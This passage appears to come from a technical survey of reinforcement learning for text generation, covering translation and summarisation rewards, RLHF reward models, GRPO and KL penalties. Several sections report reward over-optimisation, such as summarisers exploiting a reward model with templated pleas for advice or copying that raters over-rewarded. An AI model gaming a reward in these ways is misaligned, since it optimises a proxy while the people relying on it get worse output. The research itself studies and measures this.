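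BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so they designed a substitute called GLEU. It takes all sequences of one to four tokens and computes the share of the translation's sequences that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the translation. The reward is the lower of the two shares, so a model gains nothing by padding its output or leaving things out. For the baseline they used the mean reward of 15 sampled translations.

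RL raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for single models and from 40.35 to 41.16 for a combination of eight models. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. The combined system averaged 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after it, while human reference translations averaged 4.82. On English to German, a smaller dataset, RL helped during development but slightly lowered the single models' test score, from 24.67 to 24.60.

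The researchers suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that a gain of 0.81 BLEU might be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU might not match what people value. But they were doubtful enough to leave RL out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

On their development set, simpler methods achieved part of RL's gain. When the software picked the most probable translation it could find, RL raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0. The researchers then tuned two rules for choosing among candidate translations, one that corrects for length and one that penalises leaving source words untranslated. With the best settings, the SFT model reached 31.4 and the RL model 32.2. RL's advantage fell by about half because RL had partly taught the model to avoid translations that were too short or incomplete, which the two rules also discouraged.

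### Imitation scored on the whole text

The summarisation result has similar limits, because ROUGE-L rewards only closeness to the reference. RL changed how training measured that closeness. In their blog post, Paulus and colleagues explain that this could help because, after the first few words, teacher forcing "sticks strictly to the one officially correct summary", even if the model has made a different but equally good start. With ROUGE-L, a summary gets credit for the words it shares with the reference in the same order, even if the rest of the wording differs.

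The experiment is evidence that scoring whole texts can improve on SFT, at least when the training objective still includes the SFT loss. As with MIXER, it can't show how much of the gain came from the score and how much from training on the model's own outputs, which reduces exposure bias. The second explanation is perhaps less likely, because the SFT stage already used a form of scheduled sampling, with the model's own token as input 25% of the time.

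The scores also don't show whether RL reduces repetition, one of the problems that motivated the work. At test time, the software prevented all three models from repeating any three-word sequence within a summary. This rule was sensible, since the human summaries almost never repeat one, but it would have hidden much of any difference in repetition between the models.

The gain was smaller when Jiang and Bansal (2018) used the same reward, ROUGE-L, on a different summariser. In *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory*, they trained it with self-critical RL, also mixed with the SFT loss, and ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 39.22 to 39.59. Changing the network's design to make it retain more of the article gave a higher score, 40.05, without any RL.

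RL helped the same models more on DUC-2002, a set of 567 news articles that Jiang and Bansal used only for testing. It raised ROUGE-1 from 37.15 to 39.92, over seven times the gain on the dataset used for training. METEOR, which was not used as the reward, rose from 13.65 to 15.12. This is an early hint that RL's benefits might carry over to new data better than SFT's. The evidence is limited because both datasets consist of news, both metrics compare the output with references, and a change in typical summary length could account for part of the gain.

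### Did RL lead to new wording?

Paulus and colleagues did not measure how much new wording their models produced, but Kryściński and colleagues, a team that included all three of them, did so the following year. They counted the words and word sequences in each summary that did not appear in the article. In the 2017 mixed model's summaries, 10.86% of word pairs were new, compared with 52.07% in the human-written ones. For single words, the figures were about one in a hundred and one in seven.

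They then trained models with and without a reward for novelty. The combined reward was 90% ROUGE-L and 10% novelty, where novelty is the share of three-word sequences absent from the article. They multiplied that share by the summary's length relative to the reference, so that a model could not collect the reward with a very short text. These are the results on the validation set, which the researchers used to compare designs:

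| Training | ROUGE-1 | New words | New word pairs | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.21 | 2.47% | 14.10% | 25.35% |
| SFT and RL on ROUGE | 41.02 | 2.20% | 12.88% | 24.16% |
| SFT and RL on ROUGE and novelty | 40.61 | 3.19% | 22.79% | 39.90% |

RL on ROUGE made the summaries slightly less original. The drop was larger in models with an extra language network for choosing words, where the share of new word pairs fell from 15.25% to 10.90%. Copying is safer than paraphrasing under ROUGE because a phrase from the article has a fair chance of also appearing in the reference, while a paraphrase earns no credit unless the reference happens to use the same one.

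The novelty reward instead raised the share of new word pairs in the model's summaries, and it lowered ROUGE-1 by less than half a point. About half the word pairs in the human summaries used for SFT were new, compared with 14% in the SFT model's summaries. The novelty reward brought the model closer to the human figure, so RL can reduce a difference between a model and its references that remains after SFT.

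A summary can easily contain more new phrases without being any better, though. Kryściński and colleagues also inserted random words into the SFT model's summaries, which raised the share of new word pairs to 14.96%. Human raters gave the final model, which combined the novelty reward with the extra language network, 6.35 for readability, compared with 6.76 and 6.79 for two earlier systems that copied far more. They found its summaries about as relevant as those of the earlier systems.

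The measure also compares summaries with the article, so it can't show whether a phrase was absent from the reference summaries or unlikely to come from the SFT model. Testing the claim about discovery requires those comparisons. The SFT model already produced word pairs that weren't in the article, and RL made them more frequent when they increased the reward.

New wording in the output of a system that uses RL may also come from imitation. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), a network trained with RL selects sentences from the article and a separate network rewrites them. The summaries contained substantially more new phrases than those of earlier systems. The researchers suggested that this was because the rewriting network had trained on individual pairs of sentences and had learned to be as concise as the human writers.

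### A reward based on meaning

If matching exact words encourages copying and fragments, a natural remedy is to match meanings. Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) replaced ROUGE-L with BERTScore in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*. BERTScore uses the 2018 language model BERT to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities, so "drops" can earn credit when the reference has "falls".

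They compared the new reward, BERTScore, with the mixture of ROUGE and SFT that Paulus and colleagues had used, leaving out the rule that blocks repeated sequences. On CNN/Daily Mail, 66.82% of the five-word sequences written by the ROUGE-and-SFT model were repeats. With BERTScore as the only reward, 22.03% were repeats, and the share of five-word sequences not found in the article rose from 21.32% to 41.35%. Since they give no repetition figure for SFT alone, it's unclear whether RL on ROUGE caused the repetition or just failed to remove it. Their network also differed from the 2017 one, which had a built-in way to reduce repetition.

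Judges recruited online compared summaries of 500 texts from each of two datasets and preferred those from the BERTScore model. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found its summaries more fluent in 54.0% of cases and less fluent in 31.7%, and more relevant in 48.7% and less relevant in 38.5%. This model's RL training included no SFT loss, so the unreadable text of 2017 came from the particular reward used then, and RL without a supervised term does not inevitably damage fluency.

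The models ranked differently on the two metrics. Compared with plain SFT, pure RL on ROUGE raised ROUGE-L from 29.46 to 33.89 but lowered BERTScore from 62.77 to 60.11. RL on BERTScore raised both, to 30.96 and 66.93. But in one summary it produced the awkward statement that a cyclist "wins victory", where the ROUGE-trained model had written "takes victory". BERTScore also still measures similarity to a reference, so a model trained on it can depart from the reference's wording but gets no reward for having better content.

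### Does the result still matter for current models?

The gibberish endings are much less of a risk now, because current models write fluently before RL begins. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested the same approach on newer models, using BLEU as the reward for following general instructions. First, they checked how often BLEU scores matched people's judgments of which of two chatbot answers was better. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU matched 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for choosing the longer answer.

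They then trained one model with SFT, one with RL on BLEU, and one with RL on the reward model, all on the same 5,000 prompts. For RL they used GRPO, an algorithm whose baseline is the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. Another language model judged the answers, and the scores below are averages over four sets of test questions.

| Model | Before training | SFT | RL on BLEU | RL on reward model |
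|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The models in the SFT and BLEU columns learned from the same references, so comparing them isolates the effect of RL better than the 2017 comparison did. RL scored 4.6 points higher than SFT for the larger Qwen model, 1.6 points higher for the smaller one, and slightly lower for Llama. Chang and colleagues warn that the two methods work too differently for a completely fair comparison. They also needed an initial round of SFT to make Llama usable. RL on random rewards did almost nothing for the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse.

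Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B without knowing which model had written which, and did not find the BLEU-trained answers inferior. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good as the reward-model one in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues credit the change since the 2010s to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. In 2017, a model trained to maximise word overlap could produce ungrammatical text. When the starting model is already fluent, the same kind of reward can be a useful signal that takes little compute, though it remains a poor one for mathematics, where two correct answers may share few words.

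After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way, although the word opens under 1% of the references and the untrained models rarely used it. Qwen models trained on the reward model tended to use "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues think it more likely that RL amplified a slight bias from pretraining than that the models were exploiting BLEU. So RL can make a pattern common even when it is almost absent from the references and the reward is similarity to those references. In this case, the pattern was only a stock opening, which the researchers removed before they asked anyone to judge the answers.

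## What changed when the reward came from human judgement?

In 2019, OpenAI researchers began training summarisers with a reward model built from people's choices between summaries, instead of a score for overlap with a reference summary. The main experiments with this method date from 2019 to 2023 and used models far weaker than those of 2026.

### From choices to a reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early tests that people could not score texts consistently on a fine numerical scale. They asked people to pick the best of several texts instead. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each text a score $r$ and assumes that a person prefers text $y_w$ to text $y_l$ with probability

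$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function mentioned earlier. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices people actually made, with $y_w$ as the winner of each pair and $y_l$ as the loser:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

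Suppose the reward model scores summary A two points above summary B, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely change. If the person chooses B, the loss is 2.13, and training raises B's score and lowers A's in a step about seven times as large. When people disagree, the loss is lowest when the score difference matches the split, so if 70% prefer A, the best difference is 0.85. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss, so developers have to set the zero point themselves.

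Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set it so that the human references scored zero on average. They then trained the summariser with PPO on the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model from which RL started. Averaged over the model's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the SFT model. The penalty discourages the model from writing the same thing every time, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model was trained and can be trusted.

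With $\beta = 0.05$, the larger of the two RL models ended 14 nats (units of natural logarithm) from the SFT model, so the penalty reduced its reward by 0.7 points on average. Over a 40-token summary, 14 nats means each token is typically about 1.4 times as probable as under the SFT model, which makes the whole summary roughly a million times as probable.

### Raters who rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, training it to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles and Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with their own summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). For each dataset, raters picked the best of four summaries about 60,000 times. The main model went straight from pretraining to RL, without training on reference summaries. The table shows how often raters preferred its summaries to the alternatives.

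| RL summaries compared with | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| SFT summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human references | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model had learned mostly to copy. It took 71% of its sentences whole from the post on Reddit and 98% whole from the article on news, although nothing in the network was designed for copying. It copied selectively, opening 28.3% of its Reddit summaries with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% when the post began with a filler such as "hi" or "so". The pretrained model also skipped these openings, so this is not evidence that the reward taught the model to do so.

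Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the RL model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for SFT. The pretrained model already copied occasionally and was accurate when it did, so RL could reinforce copying.

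Accuracy doesn't explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Copying is quick to check, so raters who mainly look for it can get through many comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers intended. On the Reddit task, raters picked the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

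The starting model also affected how much was copied. When RL began from the SFT model, only 6% of summary sentences were copied on Reddit and 30% on news. Those summaries paraphrased more but often got names or events wrong. On Reddit, 11 of 30 were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model in 80% of comparisons. On news, 20 of 30 were accurate, and raters preferred the copying model in 74%. The flaw in this reward was in the human judgements themselves, whereas the flaw in ROUGE was a formula that credited stray words. Fitting a reward model more closely to those judgements could not have corrected it.

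### Reddit summaries that people preferred to the reference

In their 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with the raters. They trained the raters on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent comparisons in large batches so they could check quality between rounds. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries of it, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a sample of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

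The dataset had 123,169 Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, the researchers kept only posts whose own summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on these summaries, trained reward models of the same sizes on 64,832 human comparisons, and then applied RL.

People preferred the smaller RL model's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. They preferred the larger RL model's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a statistical adjustment for their greater length. Length explained about a third of the gap between RL and SFT at that size. Raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and gave the top score to 45% of the larger RL model's summaries, 20% of the SFT model's and 23% of the references.

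The biggest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary includes. In one post, a man was nervous about his first ever date, a trip to the beach. The SFT summary mentions the date and the beach but leaves out that it is his first. The RL summary says it is his first date and includes his nerves and the plan to cycle there.

This time RL did not lead to wholesale copying. In the larger RL model's summaries, 46.0% of word pairs also occurred in the post in the same order, compared with 48.9% for SFT at the same size. The smaller RL model, however, copied slightly more than its SFT counterpart.

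### What it means to beat the reference

The RL models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the SFT models, even though people preferred their summaries. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time for pairs of SFT summaries, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, for pairs of RL summaries.

No summary can beat the reference on ROUGE, so a higher score shows only that summaries have moved closer to the references. A person comparing the two can prefer the model's summary, so a win rate above 50% is evidence that the model's summaries are better than the references, which imitation does not aim for.

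The result depends on the quality of the raters and the references, however. Raters preferred the output of Ziegler and colleagues' copying model to the Reddit references 96% of the time. On news, Stiennon and colleagues' raters gave the human references an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 6.23 to a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

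Imitation alone can beat references like these. T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model fine-tuned on the news summaries, averaged 5.92. A model trained on many writers can learn what they usually do and avoid some of their individual mistakes. On Reddit, though, even the largest SFT model stayed below 50%.

The comparison also gave RL an advantage in data. The RL models benefited from thousands of hours of careful human judgement, while the SFT models learned only from what Reddit users had happened to write. A fair test would have required paying the raters to spend the same time writing good summaries, then training an SFT model on them. The researchers considered this too expensive. Their experiment shows that RL on careful judgements beats imitating casual writers, but it doesn't show whether RL would still win if the SFT model learned from carefully written summaries.

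### From Reddit posts to news

Stiennon and colleagues then ran the Reddit models on CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. The table compares the 6.7-billion-parameter models with the other summarisers.

| Summariser | Average length (characters) | Quality (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, with examples in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| SFT and RL on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
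| SFT on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human references | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 |

On news articles, the model trained with RL on Reddit scored within 0.15 points of a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. The model trained with SFT on Reddit summarized news slightly worse than the pretrained model did with a few examples. Part of RL's 0.84-point lead over SFT came from length. Within each model's output, summaries 100 characters longer scored 0.38 to 0.87 points higher, so the RL summaries' 48 extra characters might account for 0.2 to 0.4 points of the lead.

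The reward model also transferred to news, where it agreed with raters on 66.5% of comparisons, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%). This helps to explain the result, since the reward had evidently captured something about summaries in general and not just about Reddit. But the RL model was also better on Reddit, so its lead on news doesn't necessarily mean it generalised better. Testing that requires measuring how much each model's performance drops from Reddit to news.

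### Too much optimisation

A reward model is accurate only on texts similar to the ones that people compared, but RL searches for texts with unusually high scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward.

Stiennon and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained summarisers against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least.

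"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes samples from a model that had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a shared password follow nearly the same template: somebody behaves stubbornly despite a reasonable offer, and the writer begs for advice.

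The pleas may have come from the reward model. In a separate test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The smaller of the final reward models scored the original higher only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger one. Most posts in the training data came from forums where people do ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that a request for help is a sign of a good summary.

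### Measuring the decline

Human ratings are too expensive to measure this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold-standard model scored its answers.

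They tested two ways of optimising. One was RL without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$, in which the language model is left unchanged, writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

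where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Broadly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a demanding test. The researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

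Under the RL formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36 when KL divergence is 7.4, and the whole gain is gone by a divergence of 55. If a better reward model reduces $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at a divergence of 20. In the experiments, larger proxies did have smaller values of $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for RL hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

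Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model's systematic errors on unfamiliar texts. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped improving the answers. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise that varies as much as quality does. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, so only half of each gain in score is a gain in quality, but quality still rises.

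The KL penalty stopped training earlier on the same curve, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Best-of-$n$ over-optimised too, so the problem doesn't come from the RL algorithm. RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, but its gold score reached a somewhat higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for RL also fitted these methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

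Gao and colleagues' set-up leaves out errors in human judgement. The gold model's scores are correct by definition, but people can reward the wrong thing, as Ziegler and colleagues' raters did. The gold and proxy models also came from the same family and may have shared some errors, which would make real over-optimisation worse than the curves show.

### Generalisation and diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much each method's performance drops on unfamiliar prompts. They repeated the Reddit experiment with Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, comparing an SFT model with best-of-16 and RL, both built on that model. They again used news articles as the unfamiliar test. For instruction following, they used models that other researchers had trained in a similar way. They used GPT-4 to judge how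 often each model's output was better than the reference.

On both Reddit and news, best-of-16 scored highest, followed by RL and then SFT. So the reward model improved summaries even without RL training, although best-of-16 has to write 16 summaries for every one it delivers. All three scores fell by about the same amount from Reddit to news, so RL stayed ahead of SFT but didn't generalise better in the narrower sense of having a smaller drop.

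A check with human raters casts some doubt on the news result. GPT-4 rated the RL summaries above the references 24% of the time and the SFT summaries only 8% of the time, while the human raters favoured each model's summaries over the references 30% of the time. The check covered only 25 articles, with two raters each, so it isn't conclusive.

On instruction following, RL performed best and SFT worst. The models' performance fell by about the same amount on AlpacaEval, a mixed set of instructions from other sources. RL's performance fell much less than the others' on instructions that combined several steps in one prompt, such as listing the contents of a first-aid kit and explaining why each item matters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RL's advantage in generalisation may appear only when the test data differ greatly from the training data, and they describe the overall results as mixed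 after accounting for RL's higher starting point. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), a careful mixture of training data can make SFT generalise better than RL.

The loss of diversity was much clearer. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and calculated three scores:

- Variety of wording is the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length.
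- Variety of meaning uses a network that turns each summary into a list of numbers, and is one minus the average similarity of those lists.
- Logical variety rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and falls when one implies another.

They calculated each score for summaries of the same post, and again for a collection with one summary from each post. The exact figures they published are for OPT, an older family of models from Meta. These are the results for its 6.7-billion-parameter version:

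| Score | SFT, same post | RL, same post | SFT, different posts | RL, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

When asked to summarise the same post 16 times, the RL model wrote nearly the same summary each time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. In smaller OPT models and in LLaMA, RL also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike in meaning. This was a mild form of what happened to Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised model, whose summaries came to follow a template. LLaMA's summaries of a single post also became much less varied in wording and meaning, though not in logic.

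Some loss of variety is expected, since the RL objective alone favours a single best text. Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that stronger penalties reduced both the quality of summaries and their variety for a single post. A stronger penalty should have preserved variety by keeping the model close to SFT, and they don't explain why it didn't.

This lack of variety doesn't matter to a reader who wants only one summary, but it is a defect for stories or brainstorming. It also weakens methods such as best-of-$n$, which need varied candidates. In the instruction-following models, where answers were longer, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, but they doubted that their measures worked well on long texts.

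Changing the reward can reduce the narrowing. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a novelty bonus to the reward model's score. On the same Reddit task, this made summaries more diverse than ordinary PPO did, by 18.30% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14.41% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The method also increased diversity on general instructions, where it even exceeded SFT on some measures of variety in wording. Like the 2018 novelty reward for summaries, the bonus restored a quality that the original reward did not encourage.

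## Can RL find outputs that the starting model rarely produces?

RL can reward only texts that the model samples, so narrowing the model's output reduces both its variety and the range of texts that further training can reward. If good texts have a combined probability of 0.001 under the starting model, the chance that at least one appears in $n$ samples is $1 - 0.999^n$. That is 0.8% for 8 samples and 23% for 256. A 50% chance takes 693 samples, or about 693,000 if the combined probability is one in a million.

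RL's chance of finding a rewarded output depends on the total probability of all texts that would earn the reward. Any particular 40-token summary is extremely improbable, but a model may write a good summary half the time.

Rewards that give partial credit also help RL find rare texts. If a text depends on ten choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets all ten right in about one text in a thousand. If a checker gives 1 for a perfect text and 0 for anything else, all eight samples in a batch of eight will almost always score 0. But if the score rises with every right choice, as ROUGE and BLEU roughly do, the samples' scores differ from the first batch onwards, and RL can improve the choices one at a time. RL can therefore reach a rare text through more common texts that partly resemble it.

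### When every sample fails

GRPO, the algorithm in much recent work on reasoning, samples a group of $G$ texts for each prompt and converts each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the right answer's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general rule: a right answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. A single success among 256 answers would therefore have an advantage of about 16, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success once it has sampled one.

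When all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no reward signal. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$ (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026). At $p = 0.001$, 99.2% of groups of eight provide no reward signal. For at least 80% of groups to provide a signal, the success rate has to be between about 0.18 and 0.82, according to *DRIFT* (2026). A KL penalty still acts on the groups without a reward signal, but it only pulls the model back towards its starting point.

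*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that the share of problems for which the model produced no correct answer had a correlation of −0.86 with performance. But a better model also fails fewer problems completely, so the correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal from these problems slowed learning.

### How far a KL penalty lets the model move

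Suppose sampling were no obstacle and training could find the best possible policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, that policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. It handles the constraint by adding the term $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\big)$, then sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

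$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and collecting everything that is the same for all texts into a constant $Z$ gives the reweighted starting model mentioned earlier:

$$\pi_\star(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had this result by 2007, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

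In the earlier three-summary example, a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 70%, 25% and 5% to about 3%, 63% and 34%. C has the highest reward but is still less likely than B, because B started out five times as likely and C's extra 0.1 of reward multiplies its odds against B by only $e$, or about 2.7. C becomes more likely than B only if $\beta$ is below about 0.062.

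Rarity matters surprisingly little in this formula. A text with a starting probability of 0.001 ends up with half of all the probability if its reward exceeds that of every other text by $6.9\beta$. A text with a starting probability of one in a million needs a lead of $13.8\beta$. The second text needs only twice the lead, but finding it takes a thousand times as many samples, so for rare texts, sampling is usually a bigger obstacle than the penalty.

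If the starting model gives a text a probability of exactly zero, that probability stays at zero, whatever the text's reward. Weakening the penalty doesn't remove this limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward texts among those the starting model could already write. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so in principle a language model could write any text, unless the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling.

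### Choshen and colleagues' constant reward

Machine-translation researchers debated the sampling problem well before GRPO. Choshen, Fox and colleagues concluded in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that RL probably improves a translation model only where the model is already close to producing the correct translation.

They first simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a real translator. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens that started in the top ten earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable one within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had hardly changed after a million steps, about as many as they estimated for a real training run. This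 limit is serious because when their translator's first choice differed from the reference, the reference token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Next, they trained a German-English transformer with a reward based on BLEU, and its score on test data rose from 30.31 to 30.73. More reference tokens now ranked first and fewer ranked second, but there was little consistent change further down the top ten. The model also gave even more probability to the tokens that were already most likely.

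To check whether the reward had caused the gain, Choshen and colleagues repeated the training but gave every output a reward of 1. BLEU rose to 30.72, almost the same gain as with the original reward.

A constant reward carries no information about quality, but it can still sharpen a distribution. Suppose all three summaries in the earlier example earn 1 and there is no baseline. Each draw of A then raises A's logit by 0.30, and each draw of B or C lowers it by 0.70. The average change is zero because A is drawn 70% of the time, but this also means that most steps make A more likely. Translation training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so it often never draws the B or C that would reverse the increase. In the simulation, a single step with a constant reward usually increased the combined probability of the ten most probable tokens. Earlier research had found that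 sharpening alone could improve generated text, and Choshen and colleagues suspected that it explained much of RL's apparent success in translation.

### Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test with two German-English starting models. One had already been trained on the TED talks used for RL, and the other on a different collection of texts. The table shows BLEU scores on other TED talks. REINFORCE used one sampled translation per sentence, and minimum risk training used five.

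| Training | Model already trained on TED talks | Model trained on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward and baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on reference translations | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward gave no useful gain. For the model trained on other texts, it made the translations worse at the usual learning rate. The 20.35 in the table is presumably the starting model's own score, because no later version beat it. At a tenth of that rate, the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 on average.

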